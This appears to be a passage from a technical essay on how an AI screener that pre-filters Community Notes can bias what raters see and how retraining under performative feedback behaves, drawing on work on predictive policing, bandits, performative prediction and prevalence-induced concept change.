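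The damage also depends on how rigid the model is. With a single parameter, raising the score of the cases at +1 necessarily lowers the score of the cases at −1, and no setting can represent the truth that everybody has a positive outcome. A model with a separate estimate for each group would have left the rejected group's estimate unchanged. A language model used as a screener lies somewhere between these extremes, since its parameters affect its predictions for many framings at once. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a retraining method that allows for the worst plausible outcomes among rejected cases, but it requires some outside knowledge of how likely those outcomes are.

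### An urn model from policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime data to decide where to send officers, and the crimes they discover are added to the data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop for a town with one officer and two neighbourhoods. They used an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours is the system's current estimate of where crime happens.

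If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a random value from a beta distribution set by the starting number of balls of each colour. An urn that begins with one red and one black ball is equally likely to settle at any mix. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer ends up always going to the second neighbourhood. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimated rates of drug use in the two districts of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded incidents. Allocating patrols in proportion to those rates would have sent 56.7% of them to the busier district, but in the model 100% went there.

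Ensign and colleagues found a simple correction. After each discovery, the system draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. If the officer spends 90% of days in one neighbourhood, this discards 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in the other. With the correction, the simulated urns converged to the true rates. They relate the method to a standard survey technique that weights each observation by one over its chance of selection.

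The urn's runaway behaviour carries over to screeners only in part. The urn counts discoveries without dividing by the number of patrols, whereas a screener normally estimates the approval rate per note shown, so showing more official-source notes does not in itself raise their estimated approval rate. A system that learned only from past successes, with no record of how often it had tried each framing, would have the same problem as the urn. The correction carries over less well, because it requires the officer to visit both neighbourhoods at least occasionally. Reweighting cannot help the partial concessions in the gas-stove example, because they receive no new ratings.

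Data from outside the loop help a great deal. Ensign and colleagues extended the model so that residents could report crimes wherever they happened. When reports and discoveries count equally, their formula for the urn's limit gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is off by about three percentage points instead of 43. In Community Notes, volunteers' notes serve the same purpose as residents' reports if they reach raters without passing through the screener. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Similarly, volunteers' notes would have to include enough partial concessions, written well enough to represent that framing fairly.

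### Which wrong criteria last

A mistaken preference for something that raters dislike will not last. If a screener wrongly favours jokes, it will show jokes to raters, and their low ratings will correct it when it is retrained. The mistakes that survive are unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that a note must link to an official source or sound neutral. Once raters see only candidates that meet the requirement, their ratings can't show whether they care about it.

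Suppose official-source notes about the gas stoves succeed because they quote the ordinance precisely, but the screener learns to predict success from the government link. Every note it shows to raters has both the quotation and the link, so the ratings fit either explanation. Ratings of a note that quoted the ordinance just as precisely from a local newspaper could show which explanation is right, but the screener rejects that note because it has no government link.

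Fluency is a likely requirement of this kind. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that voters on Community Notes frequently confuse stylistic fluency with factual accuracy. They used GPT-4.1 to check 634 health notes that had earned helpful status, judging first whether the cited evidence was relevant to the post and then whether the note represented it correctly. Sixty-eight notes failed on relevance and another 89 on correctness, so about a quarter of the notes that raters had approved did not pass. Two human experts reviewed the 89 and attributed the errors to claims that the cited source didn't support, misreadings of the source, and overgeneralisation.

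These results show that raters approve many notes with faulty evidence, but they are weaker evidence that fluency is the reason. Wu and colleagues did not vary a note's fluency while holding its accuracy fixed, and raters may not have opened the links. Raters also respond to accuracy, or to something correlated with it, since 75% of notes with "helpful" status passed both checks, compared with only 44% of those with "not helpful" status. The checks measure faithfulness to the cited source, so a true claim with a poor citation fails. This may partly explain why another finding, cited by Laprevotte, is so much more favorable: medical professionals judged 98% of Community Notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

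In the same paper, Wu and colleagues trained a rater simulator, a small language model called HealthJudge, to predict whether a health note would earn helpful status. It reached 81% accuracy, averaged over the two verdicts, on 1,000 unseen pairs of posts and notes. Its input was the text of the post and the note, with all links removed. So a model can predict the crowd's verdict well without access to the evidence. Such a model gives a sentence the same score whether its link supports it or is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues use HealthJudge only after separate checks on relevance and correctness, but an operator who used it alone would have no protection against unsupported claims.

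### When the raters share the error

If raters do reward fluency, a screener that favours fluent notes is predicting their ratings correctly. The underrated partial concession is a different problem, because there the screener mispredicts the ratings, and showing raters the rejected candidates would correct it. A shared bias towards fluent prose would appear in the ratings of any candidates, so no sampling scheme can remove it.

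Both errors can be present at once. Suppose raters would approve 60% of fluent notes with weak evidence and 50% of clumsy notes with strong evidence, but the screener predicts that they would approve only 20% of the clumsy notes. Collecting ratings on a random sample of the clumsy notes would raise the screener's estimate from 20% to 50%, but it would not correct the raters' own preference for the notes with weaker evidence.

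The bridging score does not solve this problem either. It discounts approval that follows the main division between raters, so it can catch a mistake that appeals to one side. But if good phrasing impresses both sides equally, their approval raises the note's intercept, and the shared mistake counts as consensus.

Agreement among experts has the same limitation. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for learning from child-welfare workers' decisions where they consistently agree. The paper cautions that consistency may come from shared false beliefs or biases, and that observed data alone can't show whether it does. For notes, the remedy has to come from outside the ratings, for example from somebody who checks the cited source.

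### How selecting for consensus hides disagreement

The scoring formula creates a further difficulty for bridging systems. To recognise agreement between opponents, the system must estimate who usually disagrees with whom, and it does this from notes that divide people. A screener that selects for a high predicted bridging score tends to reject such notes.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with everything held fixed except one new rater's factor. Let y_n be the rater's rating of note n after subtracting the overall constant, the rater's leniency and the note's intercept. The remaining terms are f_u·f_n and noise. Minimising the squared errors plus a penalty of λ·f_u² is a ridge regression, meaning a least-squares fit that pulls the estimate towards zero, and its solution is

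estimate of f_u = Σ f_n·y_n / (Σ f_n² + λ)

On average, this equals the true factor multiplied by S/(S + λ), where S = Σ f_n², summed over the notes the person has rated. Notes that divide people have large factors and add a lot to S, while undisputed notes have factors near zero and add almost nothing.

The following example calculation uses invented numbers, except for the penalty λ = 0.03, which comes from the published formula. A new rater with a true factor of 0.8 rates ten notes, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.3. In one case the notes are contested, with factors of +0.5 or −0.5. In the other they are uncontroversial, with factors of +0.05 or −0.05.

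| | Ten contested notes | Ten uncontroversial notes |
|---|---|---|
| S = Σ f_n² | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Average estimate of f_u (true value 0.8) | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Chance of placing the rater on the wrong side | below 0.01% | 34% |

After ten uncontroversial notes, the system places the rater on the wrong side about one time in three. The rater would have to rate 1,000 such notes to provide as much information as ten contested ones. In the early Birdwatch data described by Wojcik and colleagues, the median rater had rated eight notes.

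The penalty in use may be much larger than 0.03. Laprevotte shows that the platform's normalisation multiplies the penalty on a note's intercept by the average number of ratings per note. If it also multiplies the penalty on rater factors by the average number of ratings per rater, roughly 120, the effective λ is about 3.6. The average estimate would then be 0.33 after ten contested notes and 0.006 after ten uncontroversial ones. A stronger penalty shrinks the signal and the noise alike, so the chance of a wrong sign stays at 34%, but the rater looks neutral instead of erratic.

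Ordinary safeguards don't catch this, because they count ratings without measuring how much the ratings reveal. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that the model pulls raters with few ratings more strongly towards zero. The version of X's algorithm in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) leaves out anyone who has rated fewer than ten notes, but a rater could meet that minimum by rating ten notes that everyone likes.

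Wrongly treating raters as neutral can inflate a note's intercept. Goyal and colleagues observe that the algorithm treats new raters as neutral until it has enough ratings to place them, and that neutral raters' judgments appear to be the most informative about a note's quality. In the earlier example, ten raters at +1 all called a note helpful and nobody on the other side rated it. With correct factors, the note's intercept was 0.12. If the system had put all ten raters at 0, it could not have attributed their approval to viewpoint, and the intercept would have been 0.69, above the threshold of 0.40. Under the heavier shrinkage now in use, ten such ratings would give 0.37, and 12 would be enough to reach the threshold. The note would still have to pass the platform's other checks.

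This effect is derived from the formula, and nobody has measured it in a running system. It would be weaker for established raters, because their factors are based on years of contested notes and most early Birdwatch notes were highly polarised. Ratings of a newly contested note would also limit the effect by helping to place the people who rated it once the formula was refitted. The risk is greatest for people who join once most of the notes they see have been screened. A screener that simulates a jury from their factors would then sample jurors who all look alike, and its predicted bridging score would be close to a plain average.

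### Does a language model generalise to what it never shows?

The gas-stove example assumes a separate estimate for each framing. A defender of screeners can reply that a language model does not work like this. It has been trained on a great deal of human argument and may have learned that conceding part of a claim can disarm an opponent. Even if raters never see a note that partly concedes the gas-stove post's claim, the model could predict from other notes that people would like one.

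Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this kind of inference is enough. They study a learner that, after some initial data, always picks the option with the highest estimated reward and never experiments. The learner is given the set of possible reward patterns and uses it to infer the value of options it hasn't tried. Whether it succeeds depends on whether there is a "decoy", a false pattern of rewards that gives the correct reward for its own best option, even though that option is not truly the best.

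In the gas-stove example, the true rates are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.70. The rates 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45 form a decoy because official source has the highest rate among them and that rate is correct. If the learner's assumptions allow a decoy, then for some initial data it has a positive probability of choosing the inferior option forever. If they rule out every decoy, its average loss per round falls to zero. For example, if the learner knew that the rates for official source and partial concession always add up to 1.30, then after learning that official source succeeds 60% of the time, it would know that partial concessions succeed 70% of the time without showing one.

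The outcome therefore depends on whether what a screener has learned limits what could be true of the candidates it rejects. Variety among the cases can help. Slivkins and colleagues consider learners that see some context before each choice, as a screener sees the post. If rewards depend on the context through a fixed linear formula and the contexts are diverse enough, the learner succeeds without experimenting. For example, a screener might rank partial concessions first for posts about taxes, learn from the ratings that raters like them, and apply that lesson to posts about gas stoves. If the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar rewards, it fails in almost every instance, even with contexts. Good ratings on tax posts then don't rule out that raters hate partial concessions about stoves.

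A neural network has no simple linear formula that links its predictions across topics, which suggests that guarantees of the first kind don't apply to it. But the theorems show only that a learner can get stuck. The probability may be very small, and a screener with good initial data may avoid it altogether. The theorems also assume that the learner's set of possibilities includes the truth. In the counterexample by Valdrighi and colleagues it doesn't, and generalisation causes the harm because the model extends what it learned from accepted cases to rejected ones in the wrong direction.

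Evidence from practice is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learn the outcome only for calls they investigate. They trained a model on the investigated calls and applied it to calls that staff would almost certainly have dismissed. With the real data, the model gave those calls low risk scores, in agreement with the staff. With partly artificial data, built so that the staff's confident dismissals were correct, the model failed to score the dismissed calls as low-risk, and its accuracy on the investigated calls did not reveal the failure.

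For a rater simulator, the reply is strongest when the model's earlier training covers the rejected framing and the candidates it shows vary in the feature that matters, and weakest when the framing is new or its appeal depends on the topic. Before closing the loop, an operator could test a particular case by removing every partial concession from the training data, training the screener on the rest, and comparing its predictions for the removed notes with the ratings people had already given them. The figures for Supernotes don't show how well a screener would do on this test, because they come from notes similar to those the network was trained on.

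## Performative prediction: retraining when the ratings respond to the model

The gas-stove example held raters' tastes fixed, so the only harm came from notes that nobody rated. A screener can also change the ratings that people do give. Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. Other predictions help bring about the outcome they predict. If a platform predicts that people will like a video and displays it prominently, more people watch it.

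### Three ways a screener changes its ratings

The model affects ratings most directly by changing raters' standards. Raters who keep seeing links to official sources may come to expect them or tire of them. Either way, they rate the same note differently than they would have before.

Writers respond to the model too. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of loan applicants who know roughly what a bank rewards. Each applicant weighs the gain from a better score against the effort of changing, say, the number of open credit lines. In the paper's simulation, applicants shift each adjustable feature in proportion to the weight the bank gives it, while their real chance of default stays the same. Developers of AI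 writers for Community Notes are in a similar position, since they can have ClaimOpinion score a draft before they submit it. If a government link raises the score, such links will appear on vague notes as well as precise ones. The link then becomes a weaker sign of a note's quality, and the next refit should give it less weight.

A note's prominence affects how many people rate it and who they are. Under the current bridging score, a note with an average surplus of 0.5 scores 0.26 with ten ratings and 0.45 with 76, even though raters like it equally well. X trained ClaimOpinion partly on notes' final status, so after retraining, its scores could reflect exposure rather than quality. A network that predicts individual ratings, like the one in Supernotes, avoids this problem, but it would still learn from an unusual group if the platform showed some notes mainly to its most active raters.

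### Repeated risk minimization

Perdomo and colleagues supplied the standard theory of what retraining does under such conditions. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for that model's loss on a single case z. In each round the operator finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

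θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

Here E is the average over the data, and argmin is the θ that makes it smallest. Perdomo and colleagues call the procedure repeated risk minimization. It is an idealised form of retraining in which the operator has unlimited data and discards everything from earlier rounds.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

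θ_S = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(z; θ)

Refitting a stable model returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if its error, measured on the data it induces, is the lowest that any model could achieve:

θ_O = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

The formulas differ only in the argument of D. The operator can check stability by comparing many models on one fixed dataset. Checking optimality would require evaluating each model on the data that deploying it would produce, and most of that data doesn't exist.

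### When retraining settles

It isn't obvious that a stable model exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount an argument made in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, independently, by Herbert Simon. If a forecaster publishes a prediction between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the prediction, then at least one prediction comes true after publication. This is because the graph of outcome against prediction is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where outcome and prediction are equal.

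If the outcome jumps suddenly as the prediction changes, there may be no prediction that matches the outcome it produces. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model's prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 therefore produces outcomes of 1, so the retrained model predicts 1. That model produces outcomes of 0, and retraining alternates between the two forever. Raters would cause this pattern if they rated a framing poorly as soon as it became the screener's favourite and rated it well again once it was rare.

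The main theorem gives conditions that rule this out. It uses three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how strongly the data react. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least average amount by which one would have to shift the cases in one set to turn it into the other.
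- **Smoothness, L**, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, is the least upward curvature of the loss. A high value means that the loss has one sharply defined minimum.

If εL/γ is below 1, repeated risk minimization converges to a single stable model from any starting point. After t rounds, the remaining distance satisfies

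‖θ_t − θ_S‖ ≤ (εL/γ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖

If any two screeners are a distance d apart and each is retrained on its own data, the retrained screeners will be less than d apart.

1. Their data differ by at most εd.
2. At any given parameter setting, the slopes of their two average losses therefore differ by at most L·εd.
3. Because each loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a difference in slope of that size can separate the two minima by at most (L/γ)·εd.

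The refitted screeners are thus at most εL/γ times as far apart as the old ones. A map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. After five rounds, about 3% of the initial distance remains if the factor is 0.5, and 59% if it is 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is dropped. In their example with a loss that is linear in the parameter, and so has no curvature, the parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity.

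Screeners break these assumptions. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. A hard cut-off makes the sensitivity unbounded. If two framings have estimates of 0.600 and 0.601 and only the framing with the higher estimate goes to raters, raising the lower estimate by 0.002 replaces the entire training set. If raters never see partial concessions, the loss does not depend on the estimate for that framing, so every estimate low enough to keep it from raters is equally stable. The theorem explains how a mild reaction by raters can die down, but it does not guarantee that any real screener will converge.

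It also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but raters have memories. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the population's next state depend on its previous state as well. In one of their examples, L and γ are equal, so retraining would converge for any ε below 1 if the population had no memory. Because people carry over part of their reaction to the old model, retraining converges only for ε below ½. Brown and colleagues also study an operator who waits for the population to settle before each refit. When some groups react several rounds late, this takes a similar number of rounds to refitting every round but requires fewer refits.

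### Stable does not mean good

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. The gas-stove screener ends up in this state, and refitting it again changes nothing. A self-confirming criterion is therefore performatively stable even though no rater's taste has changed.

A stable model can also fall short when everything is visible. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show this, and the same numbers can describe notes. Suppose half of all candidates have a framing that raters tend to like and half have one they tend to dislike. The screener predicts an approval rate of ½ + θ for the liked framing and ½ − θ for the other. The real rates are ½ ± (μ + εθ), so raters follow the screener to some extent. In general, the stable setting is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With invented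 values of μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the results for the liked framing are as follows:

| | θ | Predicted approval | Actual approval | Mean squared error, both framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable screener's predictions are correct on average. The optimal screener overstates the difference between the framings but has lower error, because its exaggeration pushes raters towards more uniform opinions, which are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting current data better) from steering (moving people to where prediction is easier), though both reduce the measured error.

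Performative optimality is therefore a poor goal for an operator who wants good notes. A screener that showed people only hopeless notes, with a 5% approval rate, could achieve a mean squared error of about 0.05, while one that showed official-source notes with a 60% approval rate could not do better than 0.24. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the sensitivity is low and the loss is strongly convex, but their result concerns predictive accuracy, not whether the notes help readers.

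### When the screener's influence is strong

Prominence can easily have more effect on an item's success than its quality does, and the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives no guarantee for feedback that strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining can recover from it. He assumes that the average rating of a candidate x has two parts:

average rating of x = α·f*(x) + β·f_t(x)

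The function f* is the stable signal, the part of people's response that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video or the appeal of a note. The screener's current prediction is f_t(x), and β is the strength of the feedback from prediction to rating. The weight α is positive and unrelated to the inequality parameter in the DeepMind experiment.

The operator refits by least squares with a penalty of δ·f(x)² on large predictions. For a single candidate whose average rating is m, this means choosing the number a that minimises (a − m)² + δa², and the answer is m/(1 + δ). The update is therefore

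f_{t+1} = (α·f* + β·f_t) / (1 + δ)

Setting f_{t+1} equal to f_t gives the fixed point:

f = α·f* / (1 + δ − β)

The distance from this point is multiplied by β/(1 + δ) in every round, so retraining converges exactly when the size of β is less than 1 + δ. With α = 0.3 and a screener that starts at zero, the predictions develop like this, in multiples of f*:

| | β = 0.6, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
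|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Round 2 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Round 3 | 0.59 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| Round 4 | 0.65 | 1.61 | 0.59 |
| Round 5 | 0.69 | 2.23 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 0.75 | none | 1.00 |

When β is 0.6, the predictions settle at 0.75 times f*, even though the screener's influence is twice as strong as the stable signal's. When β is 1.2 and there is no penalty, the predictions grow with each round, without limit. (Real ratings have a ceiling, so the linear formula would eventually fail.) A penalty of 0.5 is enough to make the predictions converge. Statisticians normally add such a penalty, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it damps the feedback.

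Feedback can also be negative, for example when raters tire of what the screener tends to select. With β = −0.6 and no penalty, the predictions alternate above and below 0.19 times f* (0.30, 0.12, 0.23, 0.16) before settling there.

In all the convergent cases, the final predictions are f* multiplied by a positive constant, so they rank the candidates in the same order as f*. For an operator who needs only this ranking, Hardt shows that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after every refit recovers it under positive feedback of any strength, apart from one exceptional starting point. Convergence can be slow, though. If 90% of an item's clicks come from its displayed rank and 10% from its quality, the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round and takes about seven rounds to halve. Hardt also explains how to estimate β by comparing successive models.

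The stable signal is the part of people's response that the model doesn't influence, and it isn't necessarily accuracy. If raters liked fluent prose before the screener existed, f* includes that preference and retraining converges to it.

A similar calculation applies to an operator who supplements scarce human training ratings with simulated ones. Hardt analyses language models trained partly on their own output, and the same algebra applies to any model that predicts a probability for each possible rating. If people supply a tenth of each round's ratings, the simulator supplies the rest and the operator discards old data, the simulator's error shrinks by a tenth per round. If the operator keeps all the old data, the error eventually falls only in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it requires about a thousand times as many rounds in total. People still have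 to rate every kind of candidate.

### Unequal feedback and hidden candidates

Hardt's ranking result depends on the feedback being equally strong for all candidates. When it varies, each candidate x settles at its own value:

f(x) = s(x) / (1 + δ − β(x))

where s(x) is the stable part of its rating. Suppose official-source notes have a stable part of 0.24 and partial concessions have 0.30, so people would prefer partial concessions if the screener had no influence. Suppose also that raters pick up the habit of expecting links quickly, which gives official-source notes a feedback strength of 0.6, against 0.4 for partial concessions. With no penalty, official-source notes settle at 0.24/0.4 = 0.60 and partial concessions at 0.30/0.6 = 0.50. Retraining has reversed the ranking, and the ratings agree with it, because raters now do approve of official-source notes more often.

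Regularization can undo the reversal. In this example, any penalty above 0.4 ranks partial concessions first again. With δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 0.273 for partial concessions and 0.267 for official-source notes. These predictions are much too low, since the official-source notes would receive an average rating of 0.40. The operator would therefore have to move any threshold that depends on the predicted level.

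The right ranking depends on the operator's aim. Official-source notes deserve their place if the aim is approval from raters as they are now, but not if it is to find out what people would approve without the screener's influence. Both aims are defensible, and an operator can't choose between them from the ratings alone.

Hardt's result has another condition, common support, that matters even more for screeners. The data from every round must cover the same range of candidates. The model can change how often each kind of candidate appears by any amount, as long as no kind disappears. With unlimited data, the refit will find the average rating of a candidate that appears in one case out of a thousand, but it can't do this for a candidate that never appears, because the data contain no ratings of it.

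The gas-stove example shows how much depends on this. Let α = 0.4 and β = 0.6, so that predictions settle at the true rates, and let the operator refit on new ratings alone. If raters see some notes with every framing in each round, the estimates move like this:

| | Official source | Partial concession |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.620 | 0.450 |
| After round 1 | 0.612 | 0.550 |
| After round 2 | 0.607 | 0.610 |
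| After round 3 | 0.604 | 0.646 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.700 |

The partial concession takes the lead after two rounds, although each expected rating gives the screener's prediction a weight of 0.6 and the stable signal only 0.4. With a hard cut-off, the screener's estimate for it stays at 0.45 indefinitely. An operator who shows people one draft in a hundred and rejects every draft of some kinds therefore cannot rely on Hardt's theorem for reassurance.

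### Do people's judgments shift?

Researchers have not measured β for any rater simulator, but there is experimental evidence that people's judgments shift after exposure to AI output or to a changed mix of cases.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a feedback loop from people to a model and back to people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged 300 sets, answering each time before they saw the network's answer. Their own "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to an average of 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last block. When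 participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's, their "more sad" answers did not rise significantly.

Part of the difference came from people's trust in AI. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed a person had given them reached only 55.3% in the last block.

When Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same small bias, it classified every set as sad. If the labels contain no other information, always giving the slightly more common answer is most accurate. Ratings of contested notes are noisy too, so a screener could exaggerate a small lean in the same way if it recorded only the most likely rating instead of sampling, as Supernotes does.

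In another experiment, 120 participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points, their estimates were about 2 points higher than at baseline. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Surveying raters about whether a screener has changed their standards would therefore give only weak evidence of whether it has.

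Dividing people's shift by the algorithm's bias gives a rough estimate of β. It is about 0.08 for the dots and 0.4 for the faces, rising to 0.75 in the last block of faces. All of these are below 1, so the feedback would die down under Hardt's formula. These estimates probably overstate the effect on note raters, who see the notes a screener chose but not its predictions. A third experiment is closer to that situation. A hundred participants looked at photographs of six people and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose white men more often after seeing managers drawn by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of whom were white men, but not after seeing abstract patterns instead.

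People's standards can also shift when the mix of cases changes, even without any AI output. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported seven studies of this effect. In six, people widened a category as clear examples of it became rare, and in the other they narrowed one as examples became more common. In the study most like note rating, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 short research proposals. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have accepted earlier. In simpler studies with coloured dots, the effect persisted despite an explicit warning and a cash bonus for consistency.

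If this carries over, a screener that removes the worst notes will make raters harsher towards middling ones. An operator who compared ratings from before and after would then underestimate the screener's benefit, and the next retraining would fit the screener to the stricter standard. Raters' standards would also stay steadier if they saw notes of mixed quality rather than only strong ones.

The evidence for this effect has become more mixed since 2018. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with 138 students and written descriptions of behaviour. As clear cases of mental illness became rare, participants labelled more of the other descriptions as illness, but the effect was small (p = 0.02) and the study had only a 65% chance of detecting it. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology studies, failed to reproduce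 a related finding about judgments of body size with 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original. It attributes the failure mainly to a design that rarely showed the ambiguous bodies. In March 2026, a researcher commented on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that nominates studies for replication, that the 2018 data reproduce the published result for the first dot study but that a student's attempt to repeat it online failed.

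The direction of the effect can also change. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast it with many visual search studies in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right. Levari and colleagues could not give such feedback, because there is no objective answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. Raters of a new note are in a similar position, because the note has no verdict until enough of them have voted. In visual search, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis covering 62 outcomes, found that the shift grows roughly in proportion to the change in prevalence. If the same is true of note raters, a small change in the mix of notes a screener selects should have only a small effect on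 their standards.

Repeated exposure also makes people find a description of wrongdoing more believable but the wrongdoing less unethical, according to *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. This suggests that a framing used in notes could gain credibility through exposure alone.

A rater simulator may fail to anticipate such shifts. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network for sequences on a category that became rare partway through. The network erred in the opposite direction from Levari's participants. On a mix in which the category was rare, it recognised only 61% of the true examples and assigned the rest to the majority category. The network was tiny, so this may be weak evidence about large language models. But Albrecht and Spektor give a more general reason for the result, which is that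 a model that minimises its errors tends to favour the common category. A simulator with that tendency would mispredict ratings when its own selections had changed the mix.

### A large and changing pool of raters

More than a million people have rated Community Notes. They read many things besides notes, and new raters keep joining, so there is reason to doubt that a screener could shift their standards very far. The laboratory results don't refute this, since they come from people who judged hundreds of cases in a row.

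A large pool of raters averages out individual quirks, but if everyone sees the same kind of note and shifts in the same direction, the average shifts too. Turnover protects more than pool size does. If half of the ratings came from newcomers whose standards the screener had not yet influenced, a feedback strength of 0.6 would fall to 0.3, and feedback would inflate the stable signal by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.5. But many newcomers will have read displayed notes on X before they rate any, so the screener may already have influenced their standards.

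There seem to be no published figures on how fast raters turn over or how much their standards drift. The available data suggest that a minority of raters submits a large share of the ratings. The June 2025 data contain an average of about 116 ratings per rater, whereas the median in the early Birdwatch data was eight. These figures come from different periods, but if ratings are still that unevenly spread, the most active raters supply most of the training data and are also the most exposed to the screener's choices.

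A slow response can still add up to a large shift. Brown and colleagues describe a population that closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to its full response in each round. If the fraction is a tenth and the model stays the same, 65% of the shift has happened after ten rounds, and the population eventually ends up in the same place as one that reacts at once. An operator who checked for drift after a single round would see only a tenth of the full shift.

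For a large open platform, missing ratings are still likely to do more damage than changed ones. Changed ratings are a greater danger for a small standing panel that judges screened texts every day. The DeepMind experiment avoided this danger by recruiting new people for every session. Weak feedback can reverse the order of two framings only if they are close. If its strength varies between 0 and 0.1 across framings, retraining can swap two of them only when the weaker one's stable part is at least 90% of the stronger one's. If we treat the true rates in the gas-stove example as stable parts, retraining could move missing context (0.55) above official source (0.60), but not official source above partial concession (0.70).

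## How the range of framings narrows

In the gas-stove example, the screener narrows the range of framings people see without changing what the generator writes or what raters like. The generator's range can also narrow if it learns from winning notes, and raters' preferences can narrow if they grow fonder of a familiar framing. An operator has to measure the screener's selections, the generator's output and raters' preferences separately, because a less strict screener helps very little once the generator has stopped writing partial concessions.

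### Counting framings

A plain count of framings is a poor measure, since it gives a framing that appears once in a thousand notes the same weight as one that appears in half of them. The effective number of framings corrects for this:

effective number = exp(H), where H = −Σ p_i·ln(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of notes with framing i, and H is the entropy of the shares. The effective number of framings is 3 when three framings have equal shares, and 1 when there is only one framing. If 28 of 30 notes cite an official source and the other two framings get one note each, the effective number is about 1.34.

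Very different mixtures can have the same effective number. Two framings at 50% each give 2, and so does one framing at 85% with six others at 2.5% each. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore interpret the number alongside the share of the most common item. This matters in practice because the lopsided mixture still contains alternatives that a change in selection could make more common.

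The result also depends on how fine the categories are. Splitting official-source notes into those that quote the ordinance and those that only link to it would raise the number even if the notes stayed the same. Comparisons over time therefore need fixed categories and a fixed labelling method.

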